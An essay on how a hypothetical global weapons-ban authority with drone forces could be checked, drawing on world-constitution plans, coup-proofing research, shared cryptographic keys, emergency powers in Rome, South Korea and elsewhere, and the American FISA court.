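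Machines that follow the law are a weak safeguard because someone has to tell them what the law is. If the operations arm writes their instructions, it can define its own orders as lawful. Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law is the true lawgiver would then apply to whoever controls the updates. The arm could also change the law itself. Viktor Orbán's government took over most of Hungary's institutions through properly enacted laws, and a machine that followed the law would have helped with every step. A vague emergency clause would give the operations arm similar legal cover.

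The tribunal could have its own channel to the machines, so that its rulings did not pass through the commander. The machines could also be designed to keep running their old version until the tribunal approved an update. But the commander's engineers would have physical access to the machines and might install an update without approval. To prevent that, the tribunal would need a key that the machines could not run without, which would give it a share of the force.

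## Can the force itself be divided?

If the machines needed a tribunal's key to operate, the tribunal would hold a share of the force without having any soldiers. An authority could also divide the force by putting several people in joint command of one army, recruiting that army from many countries, or keeping two armies that watch each other. After the Second World War, American scholars and lawyers made detailed plans for the command and recruitment of a world force. Many governments have tried keeping rival forces.

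### The Chamber of Guardians

Between 1945 and 1947, eleven scholars led by the chancellor of the University of Chicago wrote a constitution for a federal world republic. Their *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) gave a Chamber of Guardians exclusive control of the armed forces. The republic's president would chair the Chamber. The 99 members of the legislature, called the Council, and the 60 judges of the Grand Tribunal would jointly elect the other six voting Guardians from the Council for three-year terms. A former president would attend without a vote.

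The committee seldom gave reasons for its rules. Serving officers could not be Guardians, which kept generals from commanding themselves. At most two of the seven Guardians could come from any one of nine world regions, so no region could hold a majority. The Council had to approve the military budget, but it could not dismiss Guardians over an unpopular decision. Removing a Guardian required three quarters of the Council and three quarters of the Tribunal, and the Supreme Court had to confirm that the procedure was legal.

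The Guardians could propose a state of emergency, but declaring one required the approval of two thirds of both the Council and the Tribunal. The emergency lapsed after six months unless both bodies renewed it. While it lasted, the Guardians could spend extra money and account for it afterwards. The Council could question them about general policy, but the Guardians' technical and strategic decisions were final, and they could keep them secret.

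The president was the weak point in this design. Besides chairing the Guardians, he was chief justice and appointed the Tribunal's judges, normally 24 of the 60 during his six-year term. He could not sit in his own impeachment, but sixteen loyal judges could block it. Four Guardians could also unseat a colleague by predicting a revolt. He lost his seat if a majority of the Chamber expected sedition in his home region, unless all the others voted to keep him.

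The committee divided the right to give orders, but the army remained one organization. Four votes could deploy all of it, and if its generals ignored the vote, the Guardians had no other force to send.

### Clark and Sohn's Peace Force

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn paid more attention to the army. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes their 1958 book, *World Peace through World Law*, as a minimalist plan for world government. Clark and Sohn proposed amending the UN Charter so that every country would disarm over ten years, leaving a UN Peace Force as the only military. This is close to a single stabilizing authority with a narrow mandate.

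Clark and Sohn wanted to stop any country, above all a large one, from taking over the force. In their 1960 edition, no country could supply more than 3 per cent of the soldiers, so a mutiny by more than half the force would need soldiers from at least 17 countries. They kept nationals of the twelve most populous countries out of the top command and allowed no bases in those countries. The main bases would be on easily defended islands and peninsulas, and Sohn later suggested Malta, Iceland and Zanzibar, among others.

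Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, adapted the plan for a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million. They raised the cap to 5 per cent but applied it separately to the land, sea and air branches and to the officers of each. Any unit of more than a hundred would have to mix nationalities, which would make it hard for one country's soldiers to leave as a working regiment.

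They would also divide the world into 11 to 20 regions, each with 5 to 10 per cent of the troops, weapons stocks and weapons-making capacity. This would limit what a country could gain by seizing the bases near it. To hold more than half of the stocks, it would have to seize those in at least six regions. The UN would make its own weapons, so no country could stop the supply. A separate agency with its own management and budget would run the factories, and a committee of five would command the troops.

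Sohn wanted several commanders for a different reason. He feared "Caesar worship", in which soldiers become devoted to one general, and proposed a committee of five or seven, preferably from small nations. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the economist Thomas Schelling mentioned a cruder option, in which a distrustful political authority might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

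*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), drawn from a study for the US disarmament agency, was scathing about these ideas, objecting that Sohn gave no evidence that a committee could command an army or that small nations could supply officers with enough experience. The article also questioned whether soldiers without a country would be reliable. Some writers had suggested the French Foreign Legion as a model, but its senior officers were all French and desertion was a recurring problem. In 1961 the French government had disbanded paratroop battalions because it feared they would mutiny.

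The criticism of Sohn's committee is fair, although nobody had evidence that a single commander of a world army would be safe either. The weapons-ban authority has a larger problem: most of these limits protect the force from countries, and so remove some of the countries' means of restraining it. Blocs of countries could resist an abusive operations arm by withdrawing their inspectors, but that is much harder if the inspectors serve in mixed units and have sworn to take no instructions from their governments. If the force has its own factories, nobody can cut off its weapons supply either. An authority worried mainly about its own commander would do better to let several blocs each make a part that the drones need.

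### Rival forces within one state

Many rulers protect themselves from their armies by keeping a presidential guard, a militia or an armed police force outside the regular chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin compiled data on states' security forces from 1960 to 2010. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined statistical analysis of such data with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced.

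One possible explanation is that plotters find it harder to coordinate several forces than one. The case studies of twelve failed coups and four successful ones gave more support to a second explanation, that some members of a rival force fight for the old regime because they expect the new one to disband or demote them. This motive fits Madison's idea that officials will defend their branch if they have something of their own to lose, and it does not depend on voters or foreign governments.

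However, counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin's 2020 book shows that attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new rival force. The increase appeared after rulers created popular militias and intelligence services, but she found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarized police. The increase may occur because the army resents its competitor. But rulers who already fear a coup are also more likely to create such a force, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule out this explanation.

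A ruler can therefore face the same overall danger even if a smaller share of coup attempts succeed. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, roughly the historical rate. The chance of losing power is 2 per cent. If a second force halves the success rate but doubles the number of attempts, the chance is still 2 per cent, and there are twice as many fights. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) wanted to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success would hold under other measures. The reviewer's own research had found little sign that counterbalancing prevents coups.

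Rival forces can also make the fighting worse. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to where an armed rival force exists. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war, to which the United States sent troops. No outside power could step in if two forces of a global authority fought each other.

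These rival forces usually serve the ruler. A commander of the operations arm could create one to prevent the assembly from removing him, much as a dictator uses a presidential guard against his generals. To restrain the commander, the second force would have to get its orders and pay from another branch. It should also exist from the start. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) notes that dictators who split their forces run a significant risk of military retaliation, and an operations arm that already had a monopoly of force might react the same way.

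### Sharing control of one weapon

Two bodies can also share control of a weapon without each having an army. Under the two-person rule for American crews who handle nuclear weapons, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a missile from an underground control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against a disloyal or careless officer, but it does not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

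When a launch requires two people, either can prevent a legitimate one by refusing, falling ill or losing a key. A more general arrangement, *k*-of-*n* authorization, creates *n* keys and requires any *k* of them. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this with a digital key. If any two holders should be enough, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because a line through one point could cross the axis at any height. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. If the system requires three holders, a parabola replaces the line.

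Whoever puts the pieces together could keep the key and use it again. Later methods avoid this by letting each holder approve an order separately, so nobody ever has the whole key.

Suppose the weapons-ban authority's drones need three of five keys, and each holder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an improper order. If the holders decide independently, the chance that at least three approve is

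10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9 per cent. The terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five holders agreeing, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three or four holders from five.

Now suppose that the order is proper, but each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. The drones stay on the ground if at least three holders are missing, which also has a chance of about 0.9 per cent. Changing the number of keys reduces one risk and increases the other:

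| Keys needed | Chance of wrongful use | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring any three of five holders to agree is about as safe against misuse as the two-person rule. It is also far less likely to fail when the authority needs to act, because it still works if two holders are unavailable.

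These figures are for a single order. A commander who could submit fifty improper orders, with the holders deciding afresh each time, would have a 35 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The tribunal should therefore limit how often the commander can resubmit a rejected order. The protection is also weaker if the commander controls some of the keys. With two of the five, he has a 27 per cent chance of success, because he needs only one of the other three holders to make a mistake. Holders who tend to make the same mistakes, such as copies of one AI system, would also be less safe than the table suggests.

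### Which division suits a weapons ban?

Shared keys suit the weapons-ban authority better than two equal armies, because its force would consist largely of machines that can check for a key before they act. The number of keys required could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Any two of five holders might be enough to switch off a suspect factory's power for a few days, since the owner could be compensated for a wrongful closure. The chance of failing to act would be only 0.05 per cent. Destroying the factory might require four holders, which would raise that chance to 8.1 per cent, but a failure to act matters less once the factory is shut down.

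The operations arm should hold no more than one key. The tribunal and the assembly could each hold one, and two blocs of member countries could hold the others. A bloc could then withhold its key to protect its own laboratory, but it could not by itself prevent a closure or demolition.

The holders would also need protection from the operations arm. A small guard under the tribunal could defend them and the computers that check the keys. De Bruin's findings suggest that the guard's members would have a reason to resist a takeover, since a victorious commander would probably disband them. The guard should be able to hold its buildings for a few days but have no means of attacking the arm's bases. If the guard were as strong as the arm, each would have to worry that the other might strike first, and nobody would be enforcing the weapons ban while they fought.

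Suppose the operations arm attacks anyway, and flying the drones takes three keys. The arm already holds one, so it has to capture two other holders or force them to approve its orders. Clark and Sohn's followers would scatter weapons stocks so that nobody could seize most of them at once, and the holders should be scattered for the same reason. If the attackers instead kill three of the other four holders, the drones stay grounded until someone replaces the dead. The survivors should not choose the replacements, because an attacker who controlled a survivor would then gain by killing the others. Each branch and bloc could name its own replacements in advance.

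The guards could also attack the holders they protect. If one unit protected all five holders, its captain could seize every key in an afternoon. No unit should therefore guard more than two holders, and the blocs could supply guards for their own holders.

Even well-protected keys would not stop officers with ordinary guns, or engineers who removed the locks from the drones. The other branches would then depend on enough of the arm's staff refusing to take part. Shared keys also slow legitimate action. The holders need time to examine the evidence, and someone building a weapon might finish before the third holder answered.

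## What happens when a threat moves faster than the checks?

Waiting for a third key-holder is dangerous only if someone could use the weapon first. A two-day hearing adds almost no danger if inspectors find a laboratory that needs another six months of work, but it may come too late if they find a finished weapon. The authority therefore has to compare the time between detection and attack with the time a vote or hearing takes. It also has to weigh the harm from a wrongful strike against the harm from a missed threat.

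Suppose sensors suggest a 5 per cent chance that a factory holds a banned weapon. Bombing the factory would kill 20 workers, and the weapon, if used, would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of workers killed by mistake in an immediate strike is 0.95 × 20 = 19. If the operations arm waits for a hearing, and *q* is the chance that someone uses a real weapon in the meantime, the expected number of deaths from the weapon is 0.05 × *q* × 100,000, or 5,000*q*. Waiting leads to fewer expected deaths only if *q* is below 0.38 per cent.

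A commander could use this calculation to justify almost any strike, because the possible catastrophe is so large. Nobody else has checked the commander's figure of 5 per cent, either. But the arm could cut off the factory's power during the hearing, which would kill nobody. If that lowered *q* from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, waiting would lead to an average of 10 deaths instead of 1,000, fewer than the immediate strike would cause.

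### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic dealt with urgent threats by appointing a dictator. Normally, two consuls governed for a year and could veto each other, which made a new king less likely but could cause deadlock. In a crisis, one consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator whom neither consul could veto. The other magistrates kept their posts under his command.

A dictator received a particular task, such as fighting a war, ending civil unrest, or holding an election while the consuls were away. Some only had to hammer a nail into a temple wall to ward off disease. Custom required the dictator to resign as soon as he finished, and he needed the Senate's permission to draw public money.

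Later admirers, including Machiavelli and Rousseau, credited the success of the Roman dictatorship to two firm limits: a short term, which Rousseau set at six months, and a ban on changing the constitution. In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal scholar Lukas van den Berge draws on recent historical work to dispute that either limit was firm. Of 94 recorded dictators, six seem to have stayed well beyond six months, and no surviving source records a dispute about it. Seven passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. The Romans cared more that a dictator stay no longer than necessary, and they relied on *fides*, or good faith, which was a moral and religious duty as well as a legal one.

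Dictators nearly always gave up their power. *Dictator* (2022), a review of a book by the historian Mark Wilson, reports that only one dictator in 66 cases tried to stay too long. Lucius Manlius, appointed in 363 BC to hammer in the nail, began raising troops for a war instead. He had to resign before he could march, and he was prosecuted the next year. The early dictators may look better in the record than they were, since the main source, Livy, wrote centuries later and wanted to give his readers moral examples.

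The Roman dictatorship fell into disuse after 202 BC, as Rome's wars moved overseas and governors received similar powers in their provinces. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war. A new law made him dictator so that he could write laws and rebuild the state, and it gave him no fixed term and immunity for everything he did. He rewrote the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator several times, received a ten-year term in 46 BC, and took the title "dictator in perpetuity" early in 44 BC, weeks before his assassination. Mark Antony then abolished the office.

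Wilson suggests that Roman dictators before Sulla and Caesar kept to their tasks partly because they could not count on a loyal army, though his reviewer thinks this is debatable. Sulla and Caesar each had an army before they had the title. The commander of a global operations arm would also have a force before receiving emergency powers. But the restraint on the earlier dictators came largely from fellow nobles in Rome, who could prosecute them afterwards. The authority could copy this by giving emergency powers to someone who does not command the operations arm and who would return to an ordinary post when the task was over.

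### Who decides that there is an emergency?

*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, bases one of its two models of emergency power on Rome. In that model, one body declares the emergency and another uses the powers, for a limited time and only to restore the normal constitution. Modern constitutions often copy this imperfectly. Article 16 of the French constitution, for example, lets the president both declare the emergency and use the powers.

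In Ferejohn and Pasquino's second model, the legislature passes an ordinary law that gives the executive extra powers, and the courts and legislature keep working as usual. They found that established democracies now mostly prefer this model. Its weakness is that an ordinary law can easily become permanent. France declared a state of emergency under an existing statute after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. According to *Permanent Emergency*, a law-journal article, parliament made several of the emergency powers permanent in 2017, just before they expired, including the powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship.

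The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, doubted that law could control emergencies. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). No law can list every danger in advance, so someone has to decide when the normal rules no longer apply, and Schmitt thought this person stood outside those rules.

Rome is a partial counterexample, because the consul who decided on the exception did not receive the emergency powers. Schmitt could reply that the real test is who would win if the consul and the dictator disagreed about whether the emergency was over. In the weapons-ban authority, the operations arm would probably win. But this reply depends on a prediction about who would obey whom, and such predictions are sometimes wrong. *The Bound Executive* (2021) examined how countries responded to the 2020 pandemic and found that courts,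 legislatures and regional governments often restrained the executive. However, those institutions had months to act, while a tribunal facing a finished weapon might have an hour.

### Making an emergency harder to renew

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman accepted that an executive must be able to act first, but tried to make emergency powers harder to keep. Under his proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress voted. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for about two months. The first renewal would need 60 per cent, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

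In an assembly of 100, a minority of 41 could therefore end the emergency at the first renewal, 31 at the second and 21 after that. A commander with 65 loyal votes could keep emergency powers for a little over four months. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the legislature would not have to rely on the executive's account of the danger. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule: a simple majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent.

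Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge replied to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), attacking the idea that a country must set aside its constitution in times of grave danger. David Cole, another legal scholar, objected that Ackerman's plan would let the government detain people without evidence. He expected most voters to accept this because the detainees would mostly come from minorities, and he trusted courts more than legislators to protect them.

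Votes after real attacks partly support both sides. The US House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, by 357 votes to 66 in October 2001. That 84 per cent majority would have met Ackerman's highest threshold. In December 2005 the House voted to renew the expiring parts by 251 to 174, but that 59 per cent would have fallen short of his lowest supermajority. In France, however, the National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6 in November 2015, and by 489 to 26 the following July, days after an attack in Nice.

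The rising thresholds work best if the danger fades, because a new attack can bring back a huge majority, and so could a false alarm. In the weapons-ban authority, a commander who controlled the sensors could report a new threat before each vote. Those 21 dissenters would need the assembly's own analysts to check the report, and enough protection to vote against an emergency that most of their colleagues believed in.

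### How often emergencies do harm

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 5 in 100 democracies would normally begin to decline in a given year, about 8 in 100 would under an emergency. They were cautious about the cause, since a democracy already in trouble may be more likely to declare an emergency. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they argued that emergencies suit leaders who want to weaken institutions, because those leaders can bypass the usual checks while appearing to obey the constitution.

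Many governments break the law when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, possibly because each extra requirement gives a government another rule to break.

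Evidence from natural disasters suggests that emergencies should not be easy to declare. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that basic rights suffered more where governments could call an emergency more easily. They also found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency advantages, even though these powers were supposed to keep people safe. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

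In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with permissive emergency provisions and in those with a better rule of law. These comparisons between countries cannot settle how one rule would work in a new institution, but they suggest that a strict procedure is not enough if the executive expects to get away with ignoring it.

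### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tested such a procedure in December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and Yoon accused it of paralysing the government and sympathizing with North Korea. The constitution let him declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but required him to lift it if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demanded it. The Assembly had to reach that majority while soldiers tried to enter the building:

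| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 10:50 p.m. | Police begin blocking the Assembly's gates; members climb the fences |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces in the grounds |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows to enter the main building |
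| About 1:00 a.m. | The 190 members who got inside vote unanimously to end martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts it |

Cabinet review, the check inside the executive, had failed before the broadcast. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. He left out nine others or notified them too late.

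South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after President Yoon declared it, helped by people outside the government. Crowds gathered at the gates, broadcasters showed the soldiers arriving, and many members lived close enough to reach the building. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. The soldiers behaved like the reluctant officials in Dragu and Polborn's model. Members of a global assembly might be asleep on other continents, and drones would carry out orders without the soldiers' reluctance.

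The rule for ending martial law also gave the soldiers a reason to block the vote, because martial law continued until the Assembly voted against it. If it had instead expired at dawn unless the Assembly approved it, locking out the members would have let it expire.

Yoon received a life sentence for rebellion in February 2026 and appealed. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation, and using his guards to resist arrest. In November the same court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). Courts could hold these trials because the attempt had failed and Yoon had lost office, and there might have been no trial if the soldiers had reached the chamber first.

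### Tools for an emergency that never ends

A Roman dictator could resign when the war was over, but the danger that justifies a weapons ban might last as long as people know how to build the weapon. The authority therefore needs checks that work even if the threat never ends.

Automatic expiry works poorly when a danger may be permanent. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, which requires no vote in Congress. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. Requiring the assembly's approval would be better, and Ackerman's thresholds would be better still. But if the danger is permanent, the assembly must eventually choose between ending powers that are still needed and renewing them by habit. Expiry is more useful for a single order, such as a closure that ends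 after seven days unless the tribunal extends it.

Advance authorization is the only one of these tools fast enough for a threat that develops in minutes. Before an emergency, the assembly could authorize the arm to cut a site's power when two different kinds of sensor detect the banned material. Suppose the arm checks 100,000 sites a day and each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. Acting on one sensor alone would cause about 36,500 wrongful closures a year. Requiring both would cut this to about 37 if their errors were independent, but to about 3,650 if the second sensor also gave a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where the first did. Advance authorization does not depend on the emergency ending, but it gives the arm unlimited discretion if the assembly authorizes "all necessary measures" instead of a particular response to a particular signal.

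Limiting fast action to reversible steps, such as a power cut, also works in a permanent emergency. But a reversible step can become permanent through repetition. The commander could close the vaccine plant for seven days, reopen it for an hour and close it again. The limit should therefore apply to the total days of closure in a year, and only the tribunal should be able to raise it. Some threats will be too advanced for a power cut to stop.

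Review afterwards can continue indefinitely because the tribunal examines one action at a time, but the penalty may come too late or not at all. The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed that officials who must break the law in a crisis should do so openly and let the public decide whether to excuse them. As van den Berge explains, Gross prefers this to bending the constitution to fit each crisis. A global authority might have no public able to punish its commander, who would then have little to fear from confessing. The tribunal would need the power to dismiss the commander, and a copy of the sensor records made before the action began.

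If a separate body had held the power to declare emergencies, Yoon could not have lawfully acted on his own judgement. The authority could keep a small panel of judges and assembly members on duty at all hours, able to answer within minutes and with direct access to the sensors. The panel should approve action against a particular site for a particular reason, much as the consul gave a dictator a task. If it declared one general emergency, it would lose most of its value, because the arm would never need to ask again. A commander with approval to raid a factory would have to return to the panel with new evidence before acting against a newspaper that had criticized the raid.

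## Can a secret court check secret surveillance?

A panel that approves raids within minutes has to rely on evidence the weapons-ban authority's operations arm has already gathered. The arm would have to gather much of it in secret, because a weapon-builder who knew which phones it was tapping would use different ones. Someone would have to decide whom the arm could monitor.

Ordinary courts correct official mistakes largely because they work in public. People who have lost something know it and can sue. Their lawyers dispute the government's facts, and higher courts, scholars and newspapers can find fault with the reasoning in published judgments. If the arm secretly taps the vaccine plant owner's phone, the owner cannot complain because he or she doesn't know about it, and a judge hears only the arm's account.

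The United States has tried to check secret surveillance with a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after the Church Committee's inquiry into domestic spying.

### How the American court works

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the court's eleven judges from among federal trial judges, who already have life tenure. They serve on the court for up to seven years and keep their ordinary jobs. The Chief Justice alone chooses the whole court, but does not work for the agencies that apply to it.

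The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what an application for an individual order must contain. Officials must identify or describe the target and swear to the facts behind their belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They must also state what kind of communications they want, for how long, and how they will limit what they collect about Americans. The attorney general must approve the application. The government sends the court a draft at least a week before it wants a decision, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds that fall short of proof.

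Nobody represents the target, because telling the target would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. American judges also issue ordinary search warrants after hearing only the police, but the owner of a searched house finds out, and a defendant can contest the warrant at trial. The target of a secret order usually finds out only if prosecutors plan to use the results. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, counts 606 targets of individual orders in 2025, and only six criminal proceedings in which the government gave notice that it would use material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

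Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, let the court approve whole programmes when the targets were foreigners abroad. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sent the court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they wanted, such as information on terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and the rules for choosing targets, keeping data and searching it. If the judge approved the rules, analysts chose the targets themselves. They had 349,823 targets in 2025. To rule on each one, each of the eleven judges would have had to decide about 87 cases every day of the year.

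Americans could not be targets under Section 702, but the agencies also collected what Americans said to the targets, and the FBI could search those conversations without a warrant. A global authority would have no foreigners to treat differently, so it would have to choose one rule for everyone, either individual orders or programme approval.

Programme approval also makes it easy to widen a mandate. In 2024 Congress extended a power for tracking spies and terrorists to drug smugglers by adding drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence. The court refused the first drugs certification in February 2025 because the rules on handling Americans' information were not strict enough, and approved an amended version in April. The judges improved the rules, but only after Congress had widened the mandate.

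### Is it a rubber stamp?

Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it has rejected so few applications. It rejected none from 1979 to 2002 and four in 2003, according to Talking Points Memo. By the end of 2015 it had approved 38,365 and rejected about a dozen, or 0.03 per cent, according to figures in IVN's *FISA Court Rejected Zero Surveillance Requests from NSA, FBI in 2015*.

The court's defenders reply that these totals count only final applications, after the government has changed or dropped weak ones. In a letter to senators, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013) reported that 24.4 per cent of the matters it received over three months had changed substantively because of its questions. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), acknowledged that it could be a judgment call which changes were substantial and whether the court alone had caused them. The legal scholar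 Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" unless one knew how hard the court had pushed.

Since 2015 the courts' administrators have had to publish a fuller count, which includes drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would refuse them. emptywheel's *Contrary to reports we cannot say FISC rejected a record number* (2018) discussed a rise in rejections from 8 in 2016 to 18 in 2017 under the new method, and objected to calling 18 a record. In 2022 the court refused seven of 358 applications in full, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Its figures for wiretaps and physical searches in the two most recent years are:

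| Year | Applications | Approved unchanged | Modified | Partly refused | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

How often judges appear to change or refuse surveillance applications depends heavily on the method of counting. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified only eight. By the courts' own count, judges changed or refused 39 per cent of what the government first proposed.

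These changes are sometimes modest. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a "modified" order may be one that the judge shortened or made subject to a reporting requirement. Still, the figures show that the judges read the applications and push back, although they can't show whether the claims in them were true.

### What the judges could not see

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, could compare applications with the FBI's files. In December 2019 he reported on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved one application and three renewals, and Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had reported some of his Russian contacts to the CIA, a fact that made those contacts look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer had altered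 an email to read that Page was "not a source" for the CIA, and later pleaded guilty. The department conceded that at least the last two orders had lacked probable cause.

Four different judges had approved the four applications. This gave little extra protection, because each relied on an account from the same investigators.

Horowitz then examined 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a document supporting every fact they give the court. In March 2020 Horowitz reported that the files for four applications were missing and that the other 25 applications all had apparent errors or unsupported facts, averaging about 20 each. Many were trivial, such as a wrong date. By 2021 the department had told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and judged four of them material. That is a much better result than in the Page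 case, although the department was assessing its own applications.

Judges have also learned of abuses mainly from the government. In 2011 Judge John Bates found, after the government told him, that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year under Section 702. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that officials had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme, and he required changes before the collection could continue.

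In an April 2022 opinion, released a year later, the court described "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules for searching Section 702 data. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the 2020 protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found these searches in the FBI's records. The court approved the programme again because the FBI had tightened its rules.

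FBI searches for Americans then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of the programme disagree about how to interpret such figures. But the fall suggests that pressure from the court, auditors and Congress can change an agency's behaviour once someone has found the problem.

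### Outside advocates

A judge who hears only one side can also get the law wrong. From 2006 the court let the government collect records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute covering "relevant" business records. More than a dozen of its judges renewed the permission, and the court published no full explanation until after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union then sued, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the statute had never allowed the collection.

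Congress responded in 2015 by creating a panel of outside advocates with security clearance. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an advocate unless it finds this inappropriate. A 2024 law applied a similar rule to the yearly review of Section 702. The courts made four appointments in 2022 and seven in 2024, the latter involving five people. In 2024 they never found an appointment inappropriate.

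The court made only seven advocate appointments that year, compared with 352 applications of all kinds. An advocate consulted only on novel legal questions would probably not have helped Carter Page, because his case depended on ordinary facts that the FBI had got wrong. The advocates also cannot appeal on their own.

Ordinary courts sometimes disagree with the secret one. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that an appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024 supported the argument that searches for Americans need a warrant, an argument the secret court has rejected. The ordinary courts could consider the issue only because a defendant had learned of the surveillance and raised it.

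### Section 702 after its repeal

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that legislators could demand changes before renewing it. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democratic support had collapsed after Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

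The surveillance continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. The court can still oversee the programme until then. After that date, the government will generally need an individual order for each target unless Congress acts. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. In November supporters were trying to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, while opponents wanted a warrant requirement first.

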